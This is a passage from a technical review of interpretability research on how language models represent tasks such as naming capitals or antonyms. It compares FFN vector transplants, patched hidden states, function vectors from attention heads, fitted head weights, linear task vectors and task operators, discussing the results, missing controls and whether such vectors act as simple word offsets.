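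Tokenization causes further errors. GPT-2 breaks less common words into pieces and predicts one piece at a time, so a transplant can only promote the first piece of the answer. If a capital's name begins with the piece "B", as many unrelated words do, the vector would have to push the residual stream towards a fragment that has little to do with cities. A query word in several pieces creates a similar problem, because the model may represent only its first piece at the last position. For the verbs, Merullo and colleagues removed all pairs whose present and past forms start with the same token, because that token would not distinguish the answer from the query word. This makes the past-tense test fairer, but the results do not cover every verb.

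The method worked only partly on GPT-J, which has about 17 times as many parameters. The effect was strong for uppercasing, and positive but weaker for capital cities and the past tense. Merullo and colleagues attribute this to choices that must be made separately for each model, such as which prompt to take the vector from and which layers to replace. They argue that one clear positive case is often enough to advance understanding. That is reasonable for the claim that such vectors exist, but one case can't establish how common they are.

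### Hand-picked settings and missing controls

All the transplant figures above for capitals come from one vector, taken from a single question about Poland. Merullo and colleagues point out that this partly supports the result, because a vector specific to Poland would hardly work on other countries and in nonsense text. But one vector isn't enough to tell whether Poland was a lucky choice. Averaging FFN outputs over many countries would have been an obvious improvement, as averaging offsets was for word2vec.

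The layers came from manual analysis too. A model with 24 layers has 300 possible unbroken ranges of layers, and picking one because it gives good results tends to overstate the effect unless the final test uses different countries. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) used a stricter method to study capitals in three newer models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. It fitted its measurements on 15 pairs of questions, chose layers using seven or eight others, and fixed those layers before testing on 13 further pairs in each test group. Under these rules, the main test never ran in Llama-3.2-3B, because only two of the three required receiving layers met the criteria.

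The GPT-2 experiment compared the transplant only with the unmodified model, so it can't separate several possible explanations. The transplant replaces six feed-forward outputs with six vectors, and removing the outputs may itself have an effect. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that the last layer of several models suppresses correct answers in favour of frequent words. They traced part of this to the feed-forward layer. When they cancelled the whole effect in GPT-2 Small, the probability of the right capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%. Discarding the last feed-forward output could therefore make "Beijing" slightly more likely, whatever vector replaces it.

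Adding a random vector of the same length as $o_{\text{city}}$ would measure that. If it moved the right capital from 10th to 5th, most of the reported gain would have nothing to do with capitals. Randomising length and direction separately would also be useful, because a long vector may disturb the model in ways that a short one does not. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) did this for a different kind of vector in Llama3-8B.

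A wrong-relation control is harder to pass. A researcher would insert $o_{\text{past}}$, or preferably a vector from a question about currencies, into the prompt with China. "Beijing" should then keep its rank, and the currency vector should promote "yuan" instead. Random vectors cannot replace this control, because any vector from a real question about countries might promote words associated with countries, including their capitals.

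Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, ran such a control in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using attention-head outputs instead of feed-forward layers. They averaged the outputs of selected heads over questions about capitals and patched them into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which the model had answered wrongly. With enough scaling, accuracy rose. Outputs of the same heads on related questions, such as one about the currency of Japan, did not have the same effect. The gain varied widely across their 17 tasks, with the heads accounting for 10% to 90% of the performance. This supports the idea that a modern model has a separate signal for "capital of", but it is not evidence about the FFN vector of GPT-2.

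Since $o_{\text{city}}$ came from a run that ended in "Warsaw", it may contain some of Warsaw itself. Counting how often the transplant promotes "Warsaw" for other countries would have helped test this with almost no extra work.

Finally, the attention heads kept running. In GPT-2 Small, Lv and colleagues found a head that attends to the country name and moves it to the last position. Its fixed matrices also turn country names into capitals to some extent, even when applied to the country's static vector. If GPT-2 Medium has a similar head in its last layers, "Beijing" could come partly from attention, with the transplanted vector only helping it become the top prediction.

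### Removing the feed-forward layers

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the model needs its feed-forward layers for these tasks. They removed the layers from the top of the model down, one sixth at a time, and measured accuracy after each step. To distinguish the loss of a specific ability from general damage to the model, they used pairs of prompts that differ by a single character. In one version of the coloured objects task, the solved example has the answer "Silver", so the model has to turn "brown" into "Brown". In the other, the example answer is "silver", so the model can copy "brown" from the text.

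Removing 24 of BLOOM's 70 feed-forward layers (39 billion parameters) cut accuracy by 73 percentage points, to 1%, when the model had to produce the capitalised word, but by only 17 points when it could copy the word from the prompt. General damage can't easily explain the gap, because both versions of the task ran on the same damaged model. Merullo and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers retrieve information that is not in the prompt, while attention copies information that is.

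The striking BLOOM numbers, however, are for capitalizing a word, not for naming a capital city. The prompt doesn't contain "Brown" with a capital letter, but supplying it takes much less knowledge than supplying "Warsaw". The capital-cities task showed a similar pattern, but the comparison was less even. Its copying version stated the answer in an extra sentence, which, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge, made the question much easier from the start.

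*ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides similar, newer evidence for factual questions. It examines cases where Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers from memory and contradicts a document in its prompt. Some of the model's middle and later feed-forward layers were more active in these cases than when the answer agreed with the document. Scaling those layers down made the contradicting answers less likely. This is weaker evidence than the matched prompts of Merullo and colleagues, because general damage to the model could have the same effect and the paper's larger improvements also involve further training.

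Removing a component shows whether it matters, but not whether it adds the same vector each time. One could test this by replacing each feed-forward output with its average over many capital questions. If these layers add the same offset each time, the model should still answer "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland.

Lv and colleagues came close to this experiment with GPT-2 Small and 225 prompts about capitals. They approximated the output of each feed-forward layer as

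$$\tilde{m} = b + \sum_h w_h a_h + w_r x$$

where $a_h$ are the outputs of the attention heads in that layer, $x$ is the stream that enters it, the weights $w$ are single numbers, and $b$ is a constant vector. All the weights and $b$ are the same for every prompt. When they ran the model with these approximations in place of its feed-forward outputs, the average score of the right capital hardly changed (13.08 against 13.15). On this narrow set of questions, then, the feed-forward layers do little more than add a constant vector and rescale what is already there. This is the best support so far for the arithmetic picture in GPT-2, and it does not depend on one lucky prompt.

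They then looked at layer 10 of 12, where the capital first overtakes the country. The feed-forward output there is nearly at right angles to the output vectors of both words, with cosines of 0.034 and 0.048, so early decoding of this vector shows neither "Poland" nor "Warsaw". But the part of $b$ that lies in the plane of the two words points close to the direction from the country to the capital, with a cosine of 0.946. In GPT-2 Large the cosine was 0.821. These cosines are weaker evidence than they look, because a plane has only two dimensions and a random direction in it would reach 0.946 about one time in ten. They also don't measure the part of $b$ outside the plane, which is most of $b$ if it resembles the whole feed-forward output.

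### Transplants in newer models

The exact experiment on GPT-2, with FFN outputs and nonsense prompts, has not become a standard test for newer models, and researchers have mostly moved to other components. Feucht and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7b, the difference between Athens and Greece acts as an offset after a suitable transformation of the hidden states. They speculate that $o_{\text{city}}$ may be the same kind of vector, because it appears in the later layers, after the heads that copy word meanings have acted. Comparing the two vectors within one model would be straightforward.

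In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) carried out a larger transplant in Mistral-7B, an open model with 32 layers. They took two prompts with different countries and different relations, such as the capital of France and the currency of China. They copied the hidden states at the last position from the first prompt into the second, from the bottom layer up to a chosen end layer. The model should answer "Beijing" if only the relation moves, and "Paris" if the country moves with it. Counting answers like "Paris" therefore measures how often the country leaks through, which the GPT-2 experiment did not measure.

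The result depended strongly on the end layer. When the end layer was between 9 and 17, the model gave the right capital for the new country in 88.3% of cases and the original prompt's answer in 3.5%. When it was between 18 and 32, the model gave the new country's capital in only 3.3% of cases and the original answer in 94.1%. The middle layers of Mistral therefore hold the relation at the last position with very little information about the country, while the later layers hold both. Wang and colleagues also extracted the states from prompts with different query words and found that accuracy varied little, so the result does not depend on a single example.

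These rates are far above the 21.3% for GPT-2 Medium, but the experiments differed in method as well as model. The Mistral transplant overwrote the hidden state in a middle layer and left all later components active, whereas the GPT-2 transplant disabled the last six feed-forward layers and used a fixed vector. The Mistral transplant also worked about as well for the language of a country (85.5%) and the colour of a food (84.7%), where many query words share one answer. A word offset should work poorly for such relations, and GPT-2 Medium showed no "Poland, then Warsaw" pattern for languages. The success of Wang and colleagues' transplant therefore did not depend on the one-to-one structure that suits addition.

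## Extracting a task vector from examples in a prompt

Merullo and colleagues took their vector for capitals from a single question about Poland and picked the layers by hand. Extracting vectors for other tasks requires a procedure that doesn't depend on a lucky choice of question or layers. Two groups independently published such procedures in 2023, both for models with billions of parameters. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied a whole hidden state from one prompt into another. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, added up the outputs of a few attention heads. Most later methods modify one of these two.

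### Copying a hidden state

Hendel and colleagues used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which the model should continue with "Yellow". It makes this prediction at the last arrow. Their hypothesis is that the computation at that position has two stages. In the first $L$ layers, the model condenses the examples into a vector $\theta$ that represents the rule, here "name the colour". In the remaining layers, it applies the rule to the query word. In symbols,

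$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

where $T([S,x])$ is the model's output for the examples $S$ followed by the query word $x$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the first stage, and $f$ is the second.

An ordinary run cannot test this, because attention gives every layer access to the whole prompt. The state at the arrow may already contain "Corn" after layer $L$, and the later layers may go back to the examples instead of using $\theta$. The procedure closes both routes:

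1. Write the examples, then a dummy query such as "Plum", then an arrow.
2. Run the model and record the hidden state at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is $\theta$.
3. Run the model on a new prompt that contains only "Corn" and an arrow, and overwrite the arrow's hidden state after layer $L$ with $\theta$.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and see which word ranks first.

$\theta$ comes from a prompt about plums, so it contains nothing about corn, and the second prompt has no examples. If the model still answers "Yellow", it must have combined $\theta$ with the word "Corn", which attention heads can read from that word's position. Hendel and colleagues also tried to keep the query out of $\theta$ by blocking attention to the query, but that worked poorly.

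The only free setting is the layer $L$, chosen for the highest accuracy on a development set, a set of questions kept separate from the final test. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all the models, regardless of size. A state from too early a layer presumably does not yet contain the rule from the examples. A state from too late a layer probably already contains the answer to the dummy query, so the model would answer purple for corn. The transplants in Mistral-7B failed in this way once they included the layers above 17.

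The test covered 18 tasks, including translation, verb forms, operations on letters, and facts, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. On average, patching in $\theta$ kept about 80 to 90% of the models' accuracy with the examples in the prompt. Without examples or a patch, they reached only 10 to 20%. For capitals, LLaMA 13B scored 86% with the examples, 84% with the patch, and 17% with neither. The method also worked for relations in which many query words share an answer. GPT-J named a person's native language correctly 82% of the time with either the patch or the examples, and 2% of the time with neither.

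On some tasks, the patch did much worse than its average. Pythia 2.8B translated 76% of English words into Spanish when it had examples, but only 26% with the patch. GPT-J converted capital letters to lowercase every time with examples, but only 46% of the time with the patch. When GPT-J had to give the next letter of the alphabet, the patch did better than the examples (100% against 86%), so letting later layers access the examples can apparently reduce accuracy. All the answers were single tokens, so these experiments did not test tasks that need longer answers.

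If $\theta$ represents the task, it should not depend much on the particular examples or on the dummy query. Hendel and colleagues varied both to make 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, and found that vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks.

### When the examples and the vector disagree

With no examples in the second prompt, the model has nothing but $\theta$ to work from. That leaves open whether it would rely on $\theta$ if it could also consult the examples, as it can in normal use. Hendel and colleagues therefore put examples of one task in the prompt and patched in the vector of another:

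| Task in the examples | Task of the patched vector | Accuracy on the examples' task, no patch (%) | Accuracy on the vector's task, with patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Uppercase | 92 | 77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95 | 78 |
| Past tense | Gerund | 96 | 95 |

The gerund result is the most convincing. The examples called for "went" as the answer to "go", but with the patch the model answered "going". Accuracy for gerunds was 0% without examples or a patch, so the vector must have supplied the task. The list result is weaker evidence because the three LLaMA models return the first item of a list 77 to 96% of the time without any examples. A patch could succeed there just by removing the "last item" task, after which the model would return the first item by default.

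Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on $\theta$ and, after layer $L$, makes little use of the examples. At least for verb forms, the later layers evidently do not rebuild the task from the examples strongly enough to override the patch.

### Averaging the hidden state and adding it

Todd and colleagues started from a similar idea, but they averaged the hidden state over many prompts and added it to the existing state instead of overwriting it. Let $P_t$ be a set of prompts with examples of task $t$, and $h_\ell(p)$ the hidden state at the last position of prompt $p$ after layer $\ell$. The vector and its use are

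$$\bar{h}^t_\ell = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} h_\ell(p), \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + \bar{h}^t_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ now belongs to a zero-shot prompt. No dummy query is necessary, because the prompts end in different query words and the average blurs them.

In GPT-J, adding the average state for antonyms at layer 12 gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. Over six tasks, this method reached only 9.5%, compared with 5.5% for the unmodified model. Hendel and colleagues got far higher accuracy in the same model, including 72% for capitals, by patching, which overwrites the state instead of adding to it. The papers used different prompts and word lists, but this difference in method probably matters too. An average hidden state contains everything the prompts have in common, such as their layout, and adding it to a complete state produces a sum unlike anything the later layers normally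 receive. Hendel and colleagues also chose the best layer by search, while Todd and colleagues ran their main comparison at a fixed depth.

### Building a function vector from attention heads

To improve on the average state, Todd and colleagues tried to isolate the part of it that carries the task. Information about the examples can reach the last position only through attention heads, so they searched there. The procedure for GPT-J was this:

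1. **Average each head's output.** For every task, take 100 prompts with ten examples each, keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly. Record what each head adds to the residual stream at the last position. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, the average is
$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$
2. **Spoil the examples.** Make 25 more prompts per task and shuffle the answers among the examples, so that France may be paired with Tokyo.
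3. **Score each head.** Run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, replace the output of one head with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises:
$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p}\mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$
4. **Pick the heads.** Average this score, the causal indirect effect, over all shuffled prompts and all tasks. Keep the heads with the highest averages as the set $A$.
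5. **Add up their outputs.** The function vector of task $t$ is
$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in A} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$
6. **Insert it.** Add $v_t$ to the hidden state at the last position of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

Suppose the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 5% on a shuffled prompt, and restoring one head's average output raises it to 20%. The head then scores 0.15 on that prompt. A head that only passes on the query word should score close to zero, because the query word is the same in the shuffled prompt.

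The set $A$ contains ten of GPT-J's 448 heads. With more than ten, the gains levelled off for most tasks. Larger models needed more heads: 20 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and 100 of the 5,120 in the 70-billion version. The chosen heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The set is the same for every task, so the function vectors for capitals and plurals differ only in the averages being summed.

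Scoring the heads takes a lot of computation. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts each, which comes to about 200,000 runs of the model if every head has its own run. However, this has to be done only once per model, and a new task then needs only the averages from step 1. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) skips even this averaging and computes a separate vector for each prompt, as its appendix describes.

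### How well function vectors work

The main test used six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals. These were the average accuracies:

| Model | Prompt | No vector (%) | Average state added (%) | Function vector added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | No examples | 5.5 | 9.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-J (6B) | Shuffled examples | 39.1 | 79.5 | 90.8 |
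| GPT-NeoX (20B) | No examples | 6.7 | – | 57.1 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | Shuffled examples | 32.5 | – | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | No examples | 8.2 | – | 83.8 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Shuffled examples | 52.3 | – | 96.5 |

The prompts without examples are the harder test. Ten shuffled examples still show the kind of answer wanted and its format, so the model can often infer the task, and the vector has to add less information. This may also be why the average state works quite well on shuffled prompts but hardly at all without examples.

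These accuracies count only queries that the model already answers correctly when given ten examples. The 57.5% for GPT-J is therefore the share of those queries that it also answers correctly with the function vector and without examples. When Todd and colleagues repeated the zero-shot test in GPT-J on all queries, the results dropped only slightly on a few tasks.

In another zero-shot test of GPT-J, accuracy with function vectors was 83.2% for capitals, 70.5% for capital letters, 48.2% for antonyms, 47.0% for plurals and 44.7% for translation into French. For past tenses it was only 19.7%, whereas Hendel and colleagues got 76% by patching the hidden state in the same model. So function vectors are not always better than patching, even if differences in prompts and scoring account for some of this gap. They had little effect in GPT-J on synonyms, film review sentiment and athletes' sports.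 Function vectors did transfer to prompts with other layouts and to running text.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before function vectors, researchers usually explained in-context learning with induction heads, a simpler kind of attention head. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. After "Harry Potter ... Harry", for example, it promotes "Potter". This copying can't produce "Warsaw" if the examples never mention Warsaw, but it could help the model follow the pattern of the prompt. Since function-vector heads also attend to the answers in the examples, they might have been induction heads.

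Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured induction on a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once. A head's induction score is the share of its attention that goes to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. For the function-vector score, they used the causal effect that Todd and colleagues defined. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. The scores are still related, since in most of the models a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90 to 95% of all heads.

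Because of this correlation, disabling the strongest induction heads also disables some heads that carry function vectors, and losing those may be what lowers accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt therefore left the top function-vector heads intact when they disabled induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling only induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, but disabling only function-vector heads still hurt it considerably.

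This evidence is somewhat circular, because heads selected for their effect on prompts with examples are bound to matter for such prompts. Yin and Steinhardt reduced the problem by selecting the heads on 26 tasks and testing them on 19 others, but most tasks in both groups are similar short word tasks.

Earlier work attributed in-context learning to induction heads partly because it measured such learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same difference between the two measures in three more models, including one that runs some of its layers repeatedly.

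In training snapshots of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that induction helps models learn the more general function-vector mechanism. Suppressing induction heads during training could test this. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did, so function vectors can't explain all of the improvement.

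Other studies place some heads between the two types. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied sums whose answers in the examples are all one too high. It found a circuit similar to the one behind induction, except that its last heads add a "+1" function to the residual stream instead of copying a token. Each head contributed a different piece of this function, and the heads produced the shift only when combined. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) described "symbolic induction heads", which continue an abstract pattern. Their outputs can also be seen as function vectors.

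### Heads that work against the answer

A function vector gives every chosen head the same weight in every task. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this choice. Wang showed three Pythia models four pairs of digits, labelled by a hidden rule such as "A if the sum is above 7, otherwise B", and asked for the label of a fifth pair. Among the heads that responded to the labels, Wang found that some supported the right answer ("writers") and others suppressed it ("cancellers").

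Setting the output of the cancellers to zero improved accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule family, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the smallest model, on one of the rule families, removing the writers lowered the log-probability advantage of the right answer by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. A researcher who removed all these heads at once would wrongly conclude that they do nothing.

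The models could barely do these tasks. In the setting with the largest gain, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 61.4%, where guessing between two labels would give about 50%. Wang also selected the candidates differently from Todd and colleagues, whose ranking favours heads that help and should leave out most cancellers. But the heads' roles changed between tasks. One group suppressed the right answer under one rule and for capitals, but supported it for antonyms. A head that helps on average over 18 tasks may therefore still do harm in one of them.

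A newer method selects the heads in a single run of the model, which takes less computation than the causal ranking. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) first estimates what each head would add to the residual stream if it followed its average attention between the kinds of token in the prompt. It then ranks heads by how far their actual output departs from this estimate. A large departure suggests that the head is responding to this particular prompt rather than to general patterns in the language. Vectors built from the departures of the top heads transferred the task about as well as function vectors from the causal ranking.

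### Fitting a weight for each head

Another remedy is to let training decide how much each head should count. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, use all the heads and give each one a weight, which can be negative. They also compute a separate vector for each layer, from that layer's heads only:

$$v^t_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\, \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

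Each $v^t_\ell$ is added to the stream at its own layer. For GPT-J this makes 448 weights per task. To find them, Saglam and colleagues run the model on shuffled prompts $\tilde{p}$, which give it little help with the task, and adjust the weights by gradient descent so that the right answer $y$ becomes more likely:

$$\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{p}}\left[-\log P(y \mid \tilde{p};\, v^t_1,\dots,v^t_L)\right]$$

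The model's own weights stay fixed. In GPT-J, the fitted vectors were compared with four earlier methods on 15 tasks, with and without examples in the prompt. The tasks did not include world capitals. The fitted vectors had the highest accuracy in 29 of the 30 comparisons, and their lead over every other method was statistically significant in 19. Without examples, their accuracy was 53.5% for translation into French, compared with 23.4% for the function vector and 25.4% for the method of Hendel and colleagues. For antonyms it was 53.5%, compared with 35.2% and 29.6%.

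These figures count all queries, including those that GPT-J gets wrong with examples. The function vector for French scored 44.7% in Todd and colleagues' tests, nearly twice its score here. Removing their filter made little difference to their results, so the prompts or the data must account for much of this gap. Accuracies can therefore be compared reliably only within one paper.

Training for each task used a dataset of 10,000 samples and about 120,000 steps with 256 prompts each, or some 30 million prompts in all. The other methods had far less training, so part of the improvement may come from the training rather than from a better account of what the model does. Gradient descent optimizes for the right answer, so it may find a combination of head outputs that the model doesn't use when it learns from examples. Saglam and colleagues found no meaningful pattern in the fitted weights, so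 the weights don't help settle whether the model uses the combination that was found.

They have indirect evidence that the vectors restore normal processing. In small models trained on linear regression, they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the final hidden states and those of a model that was solving the task properly. The divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, was 1.10 without a vector, 0.65 with a function vector and 0.30 with the best fitted vector.

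### Matching the model's predictions with examples

High accuracy is a poor test of whether a vector reproduces in-context learning. A vector could raise accuracy merely by making the model less likely to begin a full sentence, as may have happened when Merullo and colleagues added their vector to ordinary questions about capitals. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose to compare the model's whole set of predictions instead. Let $P_{\text{icl}}$ be the predicted probabilities when the examples $Z$ are in the prompt, and $P_{\text{tv}}$ those when a task vector replaces them. The criterion is the KL divergence between the two, averaged over queries $x$:

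$$d_{\text{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{icl}}(\cdot\mid x,Z)\,\|\,P_{\text{tv}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

A low value means the vector has nearly the same effect as the examples. The measure does not use correct answers, so one can compute it for unlabelled queries.

Kwon and colleagues tested four existing methods on four classification tasks, such as finding the topic of a news item, in two models. For each method, they drew 20 different sets of examples. Sets that gave a lower divergence tended to give higher accuracy, and most of the correlations had an absolute value above 0.6. This supports using the criterion to choose among several vectors made by the same method. The criterion also favors vectors that reproduce the model's mistakes, which is useful for studying what the model does but a drawback for getting accurate answers.

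They then designed a method to make the divergence small. They prove that the divergence cannot exceed a constant times the root-mean-square distance between the final hidden states with examples and those with the vector. That distance is easier to minimise. For 256 queries $x_i$, they record the final state $h_{\text{icl}}$ with examples and the final state $h_{\text{zs}}$ without them, and solve

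$$\min_W \sum_i \left\| h_{\text{icl}}(x_i) - h_{\text{zs}}(x_i) - W h_{\text{zs}}(x_i)\right\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the entries of the matrix $W$ small. This is ridge regression, which has an exact solution and needs no gradient descent. For a new query, they add $W h_{\text{zs}}(x)$ to the final state.

They call the result a Linear Task Vector (LTV), an abbreviation Saglam and colleagues also use for their Learnable Task Vector. But the added vector is different for each query, so the method fits a linear map rather than a constant offset. The single vector that minimizes squared error across all queries is the average difference between $h_{\text{icl}}$ and $h_{\text{zs}}$. Comparing the method with that average on capitals would show how much the dependence on the query helps.

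On eight classification tasks in LLaMA-3.1-8B, the linear map averaged 75.5%, compared with 63.5% for the model without examples and 82.7% with them. Hendel and colleagues' method averaged 70.8% and function vectors 66.8%. This reverses the ranking expected from Todd and colleagues' tests, possibly because choosing among a few labels makes different demands on the model than producing a specific word does.

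Kwon and colleagues transferred the effect of the examples from a model with 72 billion parameters to one with 7 billion, and the smaller model improved by 6.4 percentage points on average. The transfer could also copy the larger model's mistakes. On a task about types of questions, the larger model did worse with examples than the smaller one, and the transfer lowered the smaller model's score by 13 points.

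### A comparison on recent models

*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha et al., 2026) tested both 2023 methods on four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with eight examples for each task. Without examples, these models scored close to zero on the word and letter tasks. On uppercasing, the patched state scored 87 to 95%, while function vectors scored 94 to 98% in three of the models but only 51% in Llama3.1-8B. On translation, the patched state scored 30 to 53%, and function vectors ranged from 0% in Qwen3-4B to 64% in Llama3.1-8B. Neither method was reliably better, and function vector scores varied more from model to model.

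Both methods did poorly at reversing a sequence, where the patched state reached at most 9% and function vectors at most 21%. They also mostly failed at removing repeated items, though function vectors reached 57% in Qwen3-8B.

Xiong and colleagues offer an alternative that starts from an exact description of what examples do to an attention head. A head's attention weights always sum to 1, so any attention that goes to the examples is lost to the rest of the prompt. Let $w$ be the fraction that remains on the rest, $u'$ the output that the head would have if it ignored the examples, and $b$ what it brings in from them. Its actual output is then

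$$u = w\,u' + b$$

The method averages $w$ and $b$ over 32 queries for each head, with separate values for different positions in the prompt. On a prompt without examples, it multiplies each head's output by $w$ and adds $b$. With this "task operator", Qwen3-8B reversed 60% of sequences correctly, compared with 67% when it was given examples.

They also tried scaling and addition separately at the fixed words of the prompt in Qwen3-4B. Each scored 0% on both translation and uppercasing, while the combination scored 67% on translation and 100% on uppercasing. However, the function vector, which is purely additive, reached 94.5% on uppercasing in the same model, so the failure of addition alone must come from adding an average shift at every head, not from addition itself.

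The methods compare as follows. The times in seconds are those that Kwon and colleagues measured on LLaMA-3.1-8B.

| Method | Where the vector is read | How it is applied | Cost | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched hidden state (Hendel and colleagues) | Last position after layer $L$, with examples and a dummy query | Overwrites the state at the same layer | One run per vector, plus a search for $L$; 28 seconds | Weak on some translations and on reversing sequences |
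| Average hidden state (Todd and colleagues) | Last position after one layer, averaged over prompts | Added at that layer | One run per prompt | Only 9.5% without examples in GPT-J |
| Function vector (Todd and colleagues) | Average outputs of a few heads at the last position | Added at about a third of the depth | About 200,000 runs to rank the heads of GPT-J, once per model; 199 seconds | Same heads for every task; results vary widely between models; little use for classification |
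| Fitted head weights (Saglam and colleagues) | Average outputs of all heads | A weighted sum added at every layer | About 120,000 training steps per task | Needs many labelled samples; may not match what the model does; weights show no pattern |
| Linear map (Kwon and colleagues) | Final states of 256 queries, with and without examples | A matrix times the query's own final state, added to that state | 43 seconds | Not a fixed vector; copies the model's mistakes |
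| Task operator (Xiong and colleagues) | All heads, at all positions | Rescales and shifts each head's output | 32 runs with examples | Not a single vector; little or no gain where examples do not help |

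## Whether the vector is a word offset or starts further computation

Inserting a single vector can make a model name capitals or antonyms, but that does not explain how the model uses the vector. The vector may work like an offset in word2vec, which is how Merullo and colleagues describe their FFN vectors. It may instead work like an instruction that later layers carry out, which is how Todd and colleagues view function vectors. They compare these vectors to references in a programming language, where a program can pass along the name of a function and run it later. In an appendix, they argue that function vectors cannot be offsets.

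The two views predict different changes in the scores of the output words. Let $S(w \mid q)$ be the score that a model gives to the word $w$ as the answer to the query word $q$, in a prompt without examples. If a researcher adds $v$ at the last position and the later layers simply carry it to the output, the score becomes

$$S_v(w \mid q) = S(w \mid q) + b(w)$$

where, leaving aside the rescaling before the output, $b(w)$ is a fixed bonus for $w$, like the one that $o_{\text{city}}$ adds in GPT-2 Medium. The formula also holds if the later layers rotate or stretch $v$, provided they do so in the same way for every query. If the vector starts a computation that involves the query word, the bonus will depend on $q$ as well.

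### Relations that run in a circle

Todd and colleagues' simplest argument concerns antonyms. Suppose that adding $v$ to "big" gives "small", and adding $v$ to "small" gives "big". Adding $v$ twice then returns "big" to itself, so $2v = 0$ and $v$ changes nothing. No offset can therefore turn words into their opposites in both directions, yet the antonym function vector works in GPT-J.

*Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) had already raised this problem for models that represent a relation as a vector offset from one word to another. It addressed the problem by giving each word two vectors in separate spaces.

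The argument requires antonym pairs in which the vector maps each word to the other. The 48.2% accuracy on antonyms does not quite establish that such pairs exist, because a vector could in principle reach nearly 50% by giving the correct antonym for only one word in each pair.

Todd and colleagues also tested longer cycles, with one vector for "next item" and another for "previous item". The word lists mixed days, months and letters with numbers and Roman numerals. With the next-item vector, GPT-J answered Monday for Sunday, January for December and "a" for "z". With the previous-item vector, it answered Saturday, November and "y". Without a vector, it repeated each query word. Adding a fixed offset $v$ seven times to move through the week would have to lead back to the same day, so $7v = 0$ and this offset too would be zero.

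However, the proof holds only if "small" has the same vector as a query and as an answer, and if the model does nothing but add. Neither needs to be true in a transformer, where the query word enters at the bottom and the answer leaves through the output matrix at the top. Write $q$ for a word's vector as a query and $a$ for its vector as an answer. The two conditions are then

$$q(\text{big}) + v = a(\text{small}), \qquad q(\text{small}) + v = a(\text{big})$$

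and they no longer contradict each other. For example, let $q(\text{big})$ be (1, 0) and $q(\text{small})$ be (−1, 0), and let $a(\text{small})$ be (1, 3) and $a(\text{big})$ be (−1, 3). The vector (0, 3) works in both directions.

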